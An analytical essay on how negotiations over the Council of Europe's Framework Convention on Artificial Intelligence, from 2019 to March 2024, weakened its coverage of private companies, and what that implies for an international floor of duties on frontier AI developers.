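# The Council of Europe AI convention: how negotiation weakened it, and what that implies for an international floor on frontier AI developers

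## The Council of Europe, framework conventions and what it means to dilute a treaty

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states based in Strasbourg, adopted it on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. States that join must ensure that activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

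The convention places no direct duty on any AI company, because treaties usually bind states, which then bind their companies. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances also binds only states, but it required member governments to make their chemical producers cut output on a fixed schedule. The AI convention has no such schedule. Its private-sector clause requires each state to address the risks from private companies, but lets the state choose whether to apply the convention's own rules to them or take "other appropriate measures".

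This fits poorly with the treaty's stated purpose. In the Explanatory Report, the convention's official commentary, the Council of Europe (2024) gives as an aim that private as well as public actors should comply with existing human rights obligations. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025) reviews the available negotiating documents and concludes that the drafters lowered the level of protection during negotiations, particularly by choosing to regulate private actors only indirectly. Whether she is right depends partly on how the Council of Europe makes treaties and partly on the baseline used to measure the reduction.

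### Who negotiates and who votes

Ten western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, and its treaties on cybercrime and data protection have attracted interest well outside Europe. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states belong to it. EU institutions can pass regulations that apply directly to companies, such as the AI Act of 2024. The Council of Europe has no such power, and its conventions, as it explains in *About Treaties*, exist in law only through the consent of the states that sign and ratify them.

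The organisation's decision-making body is the Committee of Ministers, where each member state has one vote. For the AI treaty, the ministers set up a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which began work in 2022. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote and other participants none. The non-voting participants included the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and Israel. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay also took part without a vote, as observer states, as did 68 representatives of civil society and industry.

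Formally, the United States was only an observer. Its lack of a vote matters less than it seems, because under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), a committee of the CAI's type votes only on procedure. On substance, it seeks a unanimous recommendation and, failing that, passes on the majority's view and notes the dissents. An observer may also submit a proposal, but the committee can vote on it only if a member state sponsors it. Wade Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), which draws on interviews, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although neither had a vote.

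The meetings were closed. Stoyanova notes that the public papers from the plenary sessions do not show individual states' positions and that the smaller drafting group was bound by confidentiality. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch has published some governments' comments on the first draft, but much of what is known about who asked for what comes from leaks, interviews and press reports.

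### From draft to binding treaty

The CAI held ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024 and settled its text at the last. The draft then went to the Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in the national parliaments that will later debate ratification. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Assembly proposed several amendments in its opinion of 16 April 2024. The ministers' deputies approved the draft two weeks later, and the ministers adopted it on 17 May.

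Adopting a treaty requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the states that sit on the Committee of Ministers. Adoption settles the text but does not bind any state. According to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms, a state that signs expresses its interest in the treaty and its intention to become a party. Until it makes clear that it will not join, it has a limited duty to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. A state gives its definitive consent by ratifying, but this takes effect only when the treaty enters into force. The AI convention requires five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. States that neither negotiated nor signed a treaty can usually join later by accession.

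A treaty can therefore have many signatures and still bind no one. The number of signatories is also easy to misread, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states.

### Binding force, precision and delegation

A treaty can be weak in one respect and strong in another. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties that can vary separately. Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state, so other states can invoke international law when it breaks the rule. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that states have authorized a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rule.

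The labour side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement shows that a treaty commitment can be binding without being precise. It committed the United States, Canada and Mexico to "provide for high labor standards". This duty was fully binding, but a breach was almost impossible to prove because the phrase doesn't specify how high the standards must be. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security, by contrast, was moderately precise but expressly not binding.

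Vagueness does less harm where a court can interpret the rule. American antitrust law began with a very general ban on conspiracies in restraint of trade, which courts made more specific over decades of judgments. Such courts are rare between states, and Abbott and colleagues observe that the governments a vague rule should constrain are usually the ones that interpret it. They also hold that this vagueness is generally deliberate and politically motivated, and seldom a drafting failure.

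Their classification has a row for binding treaties with low precision and low delegation, which includes the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the Council of Europe's own framework convention on national minorities. The AI convention fits there too. A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets general principles and leaves the detail to national law or later instruments. The Council of Europe seldom uses the form. Stoyanova traces the choice to a 2020 feasibility study, which compared it with an ordinary convention containing more concrete obligations and rights for individuals and companies. The study gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, more states would agree to be bound, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation.

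The framework form leaves governments a great deal of room. Under Article 1(2) parties "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may suffice. According to the Explanatory Report, those measures can include non-binding guidance, circulars and internal procedures, and the drafters say they did not intend to create new human rights obligations. To comply, a government must still assess the risks and decide whether its existing measures address them, but another state would have trouble proving that it had judged wrongly.

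Defenders of framework conventions usually cite the ozone regime. The Vienna Convention was mostly general exhortation, but two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise and elaborate rules. That is only one regime, and Abbott and colleagues mention whaling as another, where the level of legalisation stayed roughly constant. They decline to say whether regimes tend to become more or less legalised.

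### Yardsticks for dilution

Dilution here means a change from an earlier negotiating draft that narrows whom a treaty covers, loosens what it requires or weakens how compliance is checked. Precision alone cannot measure dilution. Abbott and colleagues are right to leave the substance and strictness of a rule out of their scheme, since a precise rule can demand little. A treaty could become more precise between drafts and still cover much less, for instance because of a carefully worded exemption.

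This section uses five yardsticks instead. In the table, the examples for the verb and the level of detail come from treaties that Abbott and colleagues discuss, and the other examples are illustrations.

| Yardstick | Stronger form | Weaker form |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Public bodies and companies alike | Public bodies, with companies left to each state |
| Which activities are exempt | A narrow exemption, subject to conditions | A whole field, such as defence |
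| How strong the verb is | Diplomatic archives "shall be inviolable" | Members of the International Monetary Fund "endeavor" to adopt certain policies |
| How much detail there is | A ban on agreements that fix prices | "Favourable conditions" for investment |
| How compliance is checked | A court that hears complaints | Governments that review one another's reports |

These can't be measured on a common scale, and a text can become stronger on one while becoming weaker on another. A duty that covers companies but requires them only to "endeavour" may be worth more or less than a firm duty on public bodies, depending on where the harm arises.

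Detail is the trickiest of the five. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" could produce slower traffic than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Stoyanova similarly argues that the AI convention's lack of risk categories like those in the EU's AI Act makes its obligations more abstract but not less robust. This is plausible where human rights courts can supply the missing content, as the European Court of Human Rights may do for Council of Europe members. It is much less plausible for a party such as Japan or the United States, which is outside that court's jurisdiction.

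### The baseline problem

The first draft of a treaty, taken alone, is a poor baseline for measuring dilution. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June 2022, is labelled "Proposal by the Chair". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the committee made public in February 2023, was also written by the chair, with help from the secretariat, and served as a basis for drafting. No state had agreed to either. A chair may also propose stronger terms than governments are expected to accept, to leave room for bargaining. If a clause in these drafts was later dropped, governments declined a proposal that they may never have been willing to accept.

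Later drafts carry more weight. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), of 7 July, followed the first full reading and mixes provisions that the negotiators had preliminarily agreed with new proposals from the chair. The proposals are marked, according to the disclaimer in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), so readers can tell them apart. A retreat from an agreed provision is a real loss, because states had at least provisionally accepted it. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), of 18 December, records the outcome of the second reading. Even then, every provision remained subject to scrutiny reservations, meaning that governments kept the right to return to it after checking the text at home.

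The early drafts reflected more than the chair's own preferences. Before the CAI existed, a preparatory committee of member-state representatives had adopted a paper in December 2021 on the possible elements of a legal framework. Where a provision in the chair's draft follows that paper, its later removal is stronger evidence of dilution than the removal of a provision the chair introduced.

Some of the convention's limits predate the first draft and should not be counted as concessions. Article 1 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949) puts national defence outside the organisation's scope, so a gap for military AI was likely from the outset. Under its terms of reference, the CAI was to draft a binding, cross-sector instrument containing "general common principles", with further instruments to follow for particular sectors. The convention's generality therefore comes mostly from this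 mandate. It remains to explain how much further the text moved during the talks, and by which measures.

### Breadth, depth and a floor

Hoxtell describes a tension throughout the negotiation between depth, meaning how precise and prescriptive the provisions would be, and breadth, meaning how many states would find the treaty attractive enough to join. The European Commission and many EU governments put breadth first, preferring a looser text with wide membership to an ambitious one that few states outside Europe would accept. The general claim is that each additional state at the table lowers the level of detail on which all can agree. Scholars dispute how far that holds, and the AI convention is only one case, with its own set of governments and its own mandate.

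The claim matters for proposals to regulate frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A floor is a minimum set of duties that every participating state would impose on those developers, leaving each state free to require more. Like the convention, a floor would bind states, but it would also require them to impose specified duties on companies, which the convention's private-sector clause does not.

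How strict a floor is and how precisely it is written are separate matters. "Publish a safety policy before releasing a model" is a low but fairly precise floor, since anyone can check whether the document exists. "Prevent catastrophic harm by appropriate means" requires far more but leaves each government to decide whether its own companies have complied.

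## 2019 to 2023: from the first proposal to three rival scope clauses

The earliest proposals for an AI treaty covered companies as well as governments, and the drafts did so explicitly until the first half of 2023. By December 2023 the negotiators had three competing versions of the scope clause, only one of which treated companies and public bodies alike.

### What CAHAI proposed

In May 2019 the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights published ten recommendations to governments on AI, one of which dealt with human rights standards in the private sector. The organisation's ministers named AI a priority that year, and on 11 September they created the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). According to the Council of Europe, its task was to consult widely and then examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. Only member states could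 take formal decisions, but Hoxtell notes that observer states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, could intervene and submit papers. Companies, academics and civil society groups could do the same and join the working groups.

In December 2020, CAHAI adopted a feasibility study that took a cautious approach to regulating companies. The committee observed that governments buy many of their AI systems from companies, whose interests do not always match the public's. Where those interests diverge, it wrote, a legal structure obliging companies to meet specific requirements "may be appropriate". It added that states may already have a duty under human rights law to ensure that companies respect human rights.

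The committee also compared several kinds of treaty. A new protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would have shown the strongest commitment, but it was a poor place for detailed requirements and would have sent new cases to an already overloaded court. Updating the data protection convention would have used existing regulators, but that convention covers only personal data, and states had revised it as recently as 2018. CAHAI warned that people cannot invoke rights under a framework convention, the form the negotiators eventually used, until their state has both ratified it and passed laws of its own. Anyone harmed by a company's AI system would therefore depend on their national parliament, however widely the treaty defined its scope.

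From March to May 2021 CAHAI held a public consultation, which drew 260 responses by Hoxtell's count. Most respondents supported a binding instrument, but they disagreed over whether it should regulate companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. A smaller group, mainly companies and technical bodies, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some respondents preferred to proceed sector by sector, and some thought that voluntary self-regulation could supplement or replace binding rules. The dispute over companies therefore began at least two years before the American proposal that intensified it in 2023.

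At its last plenary, from 30 November to 2 December 2021, CAHAI adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the paper on which the later drafts built. The paper recommended a binding treaty that would apply to the development, design and application of AI by public and private actors alike. The committee repeated this in the paragraphs on the treaty's purpose, scope and fundamental principles. It also wanted the treaty to define "AI provider" and "AI user", and it leaned towards giving individuals some direct rights alongside the duties on states.

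CAHAI also recommended drafting the treaty so that states outside Europe could join. It expected wide membership to give companies that work across borders a level playing field. This argument depends on the treaty covering companies. A treaty that left companies out to win American membership would not equalise the rules they compete under.

The paper did not commit any government to its contents. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote on it. The United Kingdom had a vote as a member of the Council of Europe, and later backed the American effort to leave companies out of the convention.

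### What "transversal" meant

The CAI took over from CAHAI in January 2022 with instructions to draft a binding "transversal" instrument. *EU's AI ambitions at risk*, published by the Brussels news outlet Euractiv on 6 June 2023, contrasted this mandate with the American wish to leave companies out, and implied that a treaty covering only public bodies would fall short of what the ministers had ordered.

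The word "transversal" supports that argument less than it seems to. CAHAI used it for a treaty that applies across all fields, rather than separate instruments for areas such as health care or education, so a treaty confined to public authorities could still be transversal. CAHAI's explicit recommendation on scope is much better evidence that the original plan included companies.

### The zero draft and the Commission's delay

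The Council of Europe circulated the chair's first draft as a restricted document on 30 June 2022. The draft followed CAHAI on scope. Under Article 4, states would apply the convention to AI at every stage from design to retirement, "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Under Article 12, they would have to impose duties on "providers", meaning anyone who develops an AI system to put it into service, and on "users". If a system posed a significant risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law, its provider and users would have to take all necessary measures to prevent and mitigate the harm, and keep records of the process.

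Public bodies would have faced extra requirements, such as a legal basis for each system they deployed. The ordinary requirements would also have applied to companies. A state could not have exempted its companies when it joined, because Article 26 prohibited reservations, the statements by which a state joining a treaty excludes or modifies some of its provisions.

The draft was incomplete. It required states to identify significant risks by a method based on a model in an appendix, but the appendix contained only a title and the words "Under development". So nobody could yet tell which companies the draft's strict duty would apply to.

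The negotiators made little progress on this text in 2022, largely because of the European Commission, which was to negotiate for the EU but did not receive the formal mandate it needed from the member states until November. Hoxtell found that Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until then, and that negotiations did not begin in earnest until spring 2023. One of his sources for this is a Commission representative, so the account does not rest on the Commission's critics alone.

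The delay was linked to the EU's AI Act, which was at a critical legislative stage in 2022. The Commission needed a convention that would not conflict with the Act and wanted it to reflect the Act's approach of matching rules to risk, but it could secure neither while the Act was still changing. The delay caused friction with other delegations and with the CAI itself. By June 2023, according to Euractiv, the CAI had cancelled the September plenary that was meant to endorse a final text. It expected to finish in March or April 2024, after the Act.

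### The revised draft of January 2023

The Council of Europe's revised zero draft of 6 January 2023 kept the phrase about public and private actors but narrowed the convention to AI systems used in contexts described in three other provisions. Article 5(a) concerned decisions by public authorities and by private entities acting for them, and Article 7 concerned democratic institutions and the courts. Most companies would have been covered by Article 8(a), on goods and services in "essential areas", an open-ended list that included health, housing, employment, finance and the media.

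Even there, Article 8(a) required little. A state had to ensure that AI in these areas was compatible with its domestic law and applicable international law "insofar as these require" public and private actors to respect human rights. The state would therefore have had to make companies' AI systems comply with a given right only if its law already bound companies to respect that right. The text still covered companies, but what it required of them now depended on each state's existing law.

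This change narrowed the scope but attracted little notice. Global Partners Digital (GPD), a civil society organisation with observer status at the CAI, reviewed the text in April 2023. The passage on scope in its *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) discusses the exclusion of national defence but not the new link to Articles 5, 7 and 8. GPD welcomed the ban on reservations, which the chair had kept, but warned from its experience of the UN's cybercrime negotiations that governments might reopen the question later.

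No public document connects the narrowing to a particular government. The chair wrote the draft before the first full reading. Euractiv reported that the United States had been trying to limit the treaty's scope since the first day. The chair probably knew of this objection, but it would be a guess to say he narrowed the clause to meet it.

### A drafting group without outsiders

In January 2023 Euractiv also revealed that the United States had requested and obtained closed drafting sessions for potential signatories only. Civil society groups and companies had to wait for the next plenary. In June Euractiv expected four or five of these informal meetings on the disputed points, but only one more plenary, in late October, before adoption. By contrast, CAHAI had included outside participants in the groups that prepared its texts.

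Government officials told Hoxtell that a group made up only of states would work faster and talk more candidly, since leaks of information and positions had been complicating the negotiations. According to Euractiv, the reason was that governments did not want the public to know their positions, particularly while the United States was pushing to narrow the treaty. Both explanations could be true, since a government that expects criticism at home for its position would want to negotiate candidly in private. The Commission had at first favoured an open process, but gave way after some EU member states sided with the United States and the United Kingdom.

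The CAI classified the drafting group's documents, so representatives of civil society and industry could not consult their own members about them. The committee sent these representatives treaty drafts for comment but gave them little time to respond. Civil society groups often repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegations had registered them. A government participant nonetheless told Hoxtell that these groups had influenced negotiating positions and the wording, mainly that of the Explanatory Report.

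Closing the sessions did not stop the leaks. A few months later Euractiv obtained the text of the main American proposal.

### The American opt-in proposal

The United States presented that proposal at a plenary in Strasbourg about a week before Euractiv's report of 6 June 2023. The convention would apply to AI that a state developed or used, or that others developed or used on its behalf. Beyond that, each state could "declare the extent to which this Convention shall apply within its jurisdiction", either on joining or at any later time. Under this opt-in, the treaty's rules would cover companies only if a state chose to include them. The Commission wanted an opt-out, under which the rules would apply to companies unless a state exempted itself.

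Hoxtell's interviews are the best evidence for the American reasons. The Biden administration wanted a binding treaty on how democratic governments use AI, partly to help in its rivalry with China. It did not want to get ahead of Congress, which was still debating whether and how to regulate AI. Without new legislation, the administration could act only through tools such as executive orders, and its order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. It also had authority over companies working for those agencies, so it accepted that the treaty would cover them. American negotiators argued that the United States could sign only if the treaty included the opt-in.

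This explains why the United States would not accept a treaty that obliged it to regulate companies generally. It does not explain why it refused an opt-out, since it could have joined under either model without placing any new duty on ordinary private companies. An opt-out would have required it to announce that it was exempting its companies from a human rights treaty. Euractiv observed at the time that the opt-in would spare governments this embarrassment, and Hoxtell also concludes that Washington wanted to avoid it. The limits on the president's authority were probably real, but the fight over the default seems to have been mostly about appearances at home.

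The default still mattered in practice, because a government that does nothing leaves its companies outside the treaty under an opt-in but inside it under an opt-out.

### Who supported the United States, and how well this is known

The sources agree that the United Kingdom and Canada backed the American position, but differ on who else did. In June 2023 Euractiv named Israel as the third supporter and did not mention Japan. Hoxtell, writing in 2025, names Japan and leaves out Israel. The two governments may have changed position between the 2023 plenary and the end of the talks, or one list may be incomplete.

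The evidence on motives is even thinner. Hoxtell conducted seven anonymous interviews, with a government participant, two members of the CAI's Bureau (its steering group), a Commission representative, an AI expert and one representative each from civil society and the private sector. He identifies none of them as British, Canadian, Japanese or Israeli. He describes the United Kingdom as favouring light regulation that puts economic growth and national security first, which fits its support for the opt-in. Canada, he says, seeks a balance between innovation and regulation, which fits less well. Neither source gives a specific reason for Japan or Israel. Both countries, along with Mexico, had supplied case studies for a CAHAI report in 2020, so they had followed the project from early on, but this isn't evidence of their views on companies.

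The record supports the view that the United States wanted access to the treaty without its burdens, since a government participant and a Commission official both described the constraint. For Canada and Japan, the record shows only that they took the American side, not why.

Euractiv also reported that the CAI's secretariat had gone along with the American idea because it wanted wide participation. One anonymous source suggested that the Council of Europe had a financial motive, hoping that Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it already did for the organisation's cybercrime convention. Nothing in Hoxtell's interviews confirms this claim.

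### The Commission and the EU governments

The Commission argued that AI can threaten human rights, democracy and the rule of law whether a ministry or a company uses it, so a treaty limited to the public sector would be too narrow. It wanted the text to make clear that companies also have responsibilities, even if each state could decide how to enforce them. The opt-out also came closest to the AI Act, which regulates both public and private bodies.

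The EU's 27 members held a majority of the 46 votes in the CAI, and the Commission kept them in line by invoking the duty of sincere cooperation, which obliges member states to act together with the Union. But adoption required two-thirds, and 27 of 46 is about 59 per cent, so the EU would have needed some support from other European states.

The more important limit was what the EU governments wanted. Hoxtell lists Germany, France, Spain, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania among those that put wide membership first. His sources include press reports from 2024, so the list may reflect these governments' later positions more than their initial ones. But their reasoning is clear enough. Officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention, and that the convention could not weaken the Act. A loose private-sector clause would therefore take little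 protection away from people in the EU, while a strict one might drive away the United States.

The Commission's delay had strengthened this reasoning, because waiting for the AI Act ensured that EU countries would have detailed rules of their own whatever the convention contained. As far as the interviews show, the Commission sincerely opposed the opt-in, but the EU had little to lose domestically by giving way.

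### Civil society and industry

Civil society organisations had the most to lose from the opt-in. AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law pressed for enforceable rights, independent oversight and bans on some uses of AI. They also argued that most of AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law come from how companies design and use it. If they were right, a treaty covering only public bodies would leave out most of the problem. Their claim is hard to verify in general, but it is strongest for the general-purpose models that a few companies build and sell to everyone else.

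Industry participants, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce, were much quieter. They asked for a narrow definition of AI in line with the one used by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. They also wanted rules that did not conflict with the AI Act and that distinguished between the responsibilities of different kinds of company. They made few other demands because they could see early on that the treaty would set high-level principles for governments to interpret. American companies expected no new rules from it, and companies operating in the EU already had the AI Act to deal with.

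Hoxtell draws this picture partly from a private-sector interviewee, who has reason to play down industry's influence, but the attendance lists also support it. Private-sector participation in plenaries fell considerably after the CAI released its working draft in July 2023. Hoxtell takes this as a sign that companies were comfortable with the direction of the text. Companies may also have had less reason to come because the main drafting had by then moved into sessions they could not attend.

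### The working draft of July 2023

The Council of Europe's working draft of 7 July 2023 dropped both the phrase about public and private actors and the link to essential areas. Under Article 4, the convention would apply to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever ran it. Read literally, this clause covered more companies than the January draft did, so if companies were comfortable with the July draft, the scope clause was not the reason.

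But the guarantees around the clause had become weaker. The definitions of "provider" and "user" were gone, as were the provisions that explicitly required states to impose duties on developers. The ban on reservations was now in square brackets, which mark disputed text. A footnote recorded the view that reservations should in principle be unnecessary, but left the decision until the CAI had examined the other chapters. If the negotiators had later allowed reservations, any state could have accepted the broad clause and excluded its companies from it.

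The clause was one of the chair's marked proposals, which the committee had not yet discussed, so the change of wording was not a concession by any government. It may have been an attempt to postpone the argument by describing the systems the treaty covered without saying who operated them.

### Options A, B and C

The postponement lasted about five months. The Council of Europe (2023) published the result of the second reading on 18 December, with three options for the scope clause and separate sets of options on national security. Any of these options would have affected companies only through national law.

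Suppose a recruitment company uses an AI system to interview job applicants for private employers, and the system rejects some of them. Two articles of the December draft would matter most to the company. Article 15 dealt with telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. Article 16 required states to take measures on risk, including documentation, records of harmful effects and, if appropriate, testing before first use. Both articles still contained disputed wording, and all of Article 16 was in brackets.

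**Option A** kept the approach of the July draft. The convention would apply to all activities in the lifecycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, and the clause did not distinguish between public and private actors. The state would have to apply both articles to the recruitment company, just as it would to a public employment office, though it could choose between legislation and other measures and ask less of low-risk systems.

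**Option B** would apply the convention in full to public authorities and to entities acting on their behalf. For other private entities, each state would undertake "to take appropriate steps for the realisation of this Convention". A government might meet this by passing a law on automated interviews. It might instead publish guidance for recruiters, or point to its existing law on discrimination, and claim to have taken appropriate steps, which would leave the company with no new duty. If the company interviewed candidates for a government department, the full convention would apply to that work. It was less clear whether the full convention would apply to a firm that sold its software to the department, since it is debatable whether a seller acts on its customer's behalf.

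**Option C** had the same broad scope as Option A but set different standards for public bodies and private entities. States would take "all appropriate measures, including legislation" to ensure that public bodies complied. For private entities, they would take steps to "address progressively" the risks and impacts, in accordance with the convention's requirements. The treaty would cover the recruitment company from the start, but its government could start with other sectors, perhaps hospitals or banks, and turn to recruiters later, with no deadline.

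Options B and C are more similar than they appear. Option C seems stronger because it formally covers companies and requires the state to keep moving towards the convention's standards, but the word "progressively" lets a government excuse having done nothing yet about recruiters. Option B has no such word, so a government that had taken no steps would find its position harder to defend. Another state would struggle to prove a breach of either option.

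All three options covered design and development, so they also concerned companies that build AI systems for others to use. Under Option A, a state would have had to apply the convention to a developer of general-purpose models within its jurisdiction. Under B and C, it would have had to take the same appropriate or progressive steps as for the recruiter. There was a separate dispute over how much of a developer's work would count as exempt research.

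None of the options was the opt-in that the United States had proposed in June or the opt-out that the Commission preferred. Option A was stricter than an opt-out because it gave states no right to exempt their companies. Option B came nearest to the American position because it fully covered only public bodies and their contractors, but it still required some action on the rest of the private sector. Under the June proposal, a government that made no declaration would have had no obligations concerning the recruitment company.

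## January to March 2024: the compromise on private companies

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) had two plenary meetings left to choose among the three scope clauses in the December draft. In mid-March 2024 it settled on a different private-sector clause, which is the one in the adopted treaty.

### Deadlock in January

The European Commission went into the January meeting opposed to the American plan. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector from potential international AI treaty* gives a legal reason, that leaving companies out by default would conflict with international law. This argument presumably rests on states' duty to protect people from abuses by private parties, which the European Court of Human Rights has developed in its case law. That court has no authority over the United States, Canada or Japan, so the argument carried least weight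 with the governments the Commission most needed to persuade.

The plenary of 23 to 26 January ended in stalemate. According to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Akin describes all five as observers, but the United Kingdom was a full member with a vote.

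Euractiv and Hoxtell differ on whether Israel or Japan was on the American side. Akin names both, as does Lamont (2024) in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*. The most likely explanation is that Euractiv's and Hoxtell's lists were both incomplete and that neither government changed sides.

The threats are less certain. Akin quotes no official and names no source, though Hoxtell's interviews support the claim for the United States. For the other four governments the evidence is second-hand, and a warning that a government would find it hard to sign can easily be retold as a threat.

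### The Commission's opt-out

In January the Commission again offered its opt-out. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes the offer as an attempt to meet American concerns and reports that the plenary could not decide on it.

The law firm Squire Patton Boggs writes that the offer would have let states opt out of certain obligations for private entities, with "temporal limitations". It does not explain the phrase, and the other accounts of the talks do not mention a time limit. The phrase may mean that an exemption would have expired unless the state renewed it. If so, a government would have had to defend its decision to keep its companies outside a human rights treaty every few years. That would have made the offer less attractive to Washington, which was already reluctant to announce an exemption even once.

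Negotiators were still considering opt-out clauses before the final plenary in March. The CAI did not publish that version of the draft, but *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) describes it. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, had followed the talks on the Assembly's behalf. Under one proposal, a state could opt out only on strict conditions and would still have had to take appropriate steps on the risks from private companies. Ævarsdóttir preferred Option A, which treated companies and public bodies alike, but would have accepted this proposal. It would have let a minority of states exclude their companies while the treaty covered companies everywhere else.

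Campaigners made a similar argument in a letter to the American Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, which Ævarsdóttir quotes. They wrote that if the State Department saw a conflict with American law, it should take an exception for itself and not ask every other country to sacrifice safeguards. This overstates the American proposal's effect on other countries, because any government could still have applied the treaty to its own companies. But those governments would have lost the assurance that their treaty partners would normally do the same.

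### The March deal

The Commission also faced pressure from EU governments that put wide membership first. Squire Patton Boggs concludes that this pressure forced it to be more flexible. The firm names the same eight governments as Hoxtell, in the same order, so the two lists probably share a source. Even so, the Commission could not credibly threaten to finish the treaty without the United States when the EU's larger member states wanted it included.

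The United States, with Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, was still pushing to keep companies out of the treaty in the week of the last plenary, according to *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE's *Landmark agreement reached on Council of Europe's AI treaty* reports that the Commission and the American delegation did most of the negotiating on scope, and that a plenary met late in the evening to deal with the contentious points. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the plenaries but not the drafting group, complains that the group settled the scope clause at the end and brought it to the plenary with no time for meaningful analysis or debate. The most disputed clause in the treaty therefore received less outside scrutiny than the three options it replaced. The CAI sent the finished draft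 to the Council of Europe's ministers on 15 March.

The American side obtained its main demand, that the treaty's detailed rules would apply to ordinary companies only in states that chose to apply them. Hoxtell credits the Commission with the requirement that each state declare how it will deal with private companies. According to Ævarsdóttir, the compromise also included a reporting duty. Each party must report to the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, within two years of joining and periodically after that, and the reports must cover what it has done about private companies.

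Hoxtell also credits the EU's resistance with bringing companies that work for public bodies under the treaty. This is doubtful, because the American proposal of June 2023 already covered such companies.

### Companies acting for the state

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities of public authorities, "or private actors acting on their behalf", and a state cannot change this through its declaration. The Explanatory Report defines a public authority as any body governed by public law, from a supranational institution to a municipality, or any private person exercising official powers. It counts companies as acting on a public authority's behalf if they work under contract with one or provide public services, and it also mentions public procurement.

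Stoyanova connects this provision to the general international rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what a company does if the state's law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, or if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a city hires a company to screen benefit claims with an AI system, for example, the state must apply the whole convention to that screening, even if the company makes the decisions.

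It's less clear how the convention applies when a ministry buys access to a general-purpose model. The ministry's own use falls under subparagraph (a), and the mention of procurement suggests that the purchase does too. But the developer trained the model for the whole market, probably before the ministry became a customer, so it is hard to argue that the developer trained it on the ministry's behalf. Most of the developer's work would then fall under subparagraph (b), though the ministry might demand documentation from the developer to meet the convention's transparency requirements.

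### The duty to address other private risks

Subparagraph (b) covers all other private activity that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party "shall address" the risks and impacts of that activity "in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention". Article 1 defines the object and purpose as ensuring that AI activities are "fully consistent" with those three values.

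According to the Explanatory Report, the reference to object and purpose brings all the concepts of Article 1 into the clause, so a government must adopt or maintain measures and cooperate with the other parties, not merely acknowledge the risks. Article 1 also requires measures to reflect how severe and how probable the harm is. A government that responded to a grave and likely harm only by publishing a leaflet would therefore have a weaker case that it had complied than one that did the same for a trivial harm.

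The Explanatory Report also makes the duty easier to meet by allowing "administrative and voluntary measures", so a government-encouraged industry code of conduct might count. The adopted wording is also looser than Option B in the December draft, which would have had states take appropriate steps "for the realisation of this Convention". The final text ties the duty only to the treaty's aims, rather than to everything in the treaty.

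Each party can then either apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures". Those chapters contain nearly all of the convention's substantive rules, including its principles, remedies and risk management. In the recruitment example, a state that applied the chapters would have to make sure that rejected applicants had accessible remedies if the system violated their rights, and that somebody assessed the system's risks. A state that chose other measures could rely on guidance or existing law, as under Option B. The clause does not appear to stop a government from mixing the two, for instance by applying the chapters to banks and hospitals and using other measures for all other private actors.

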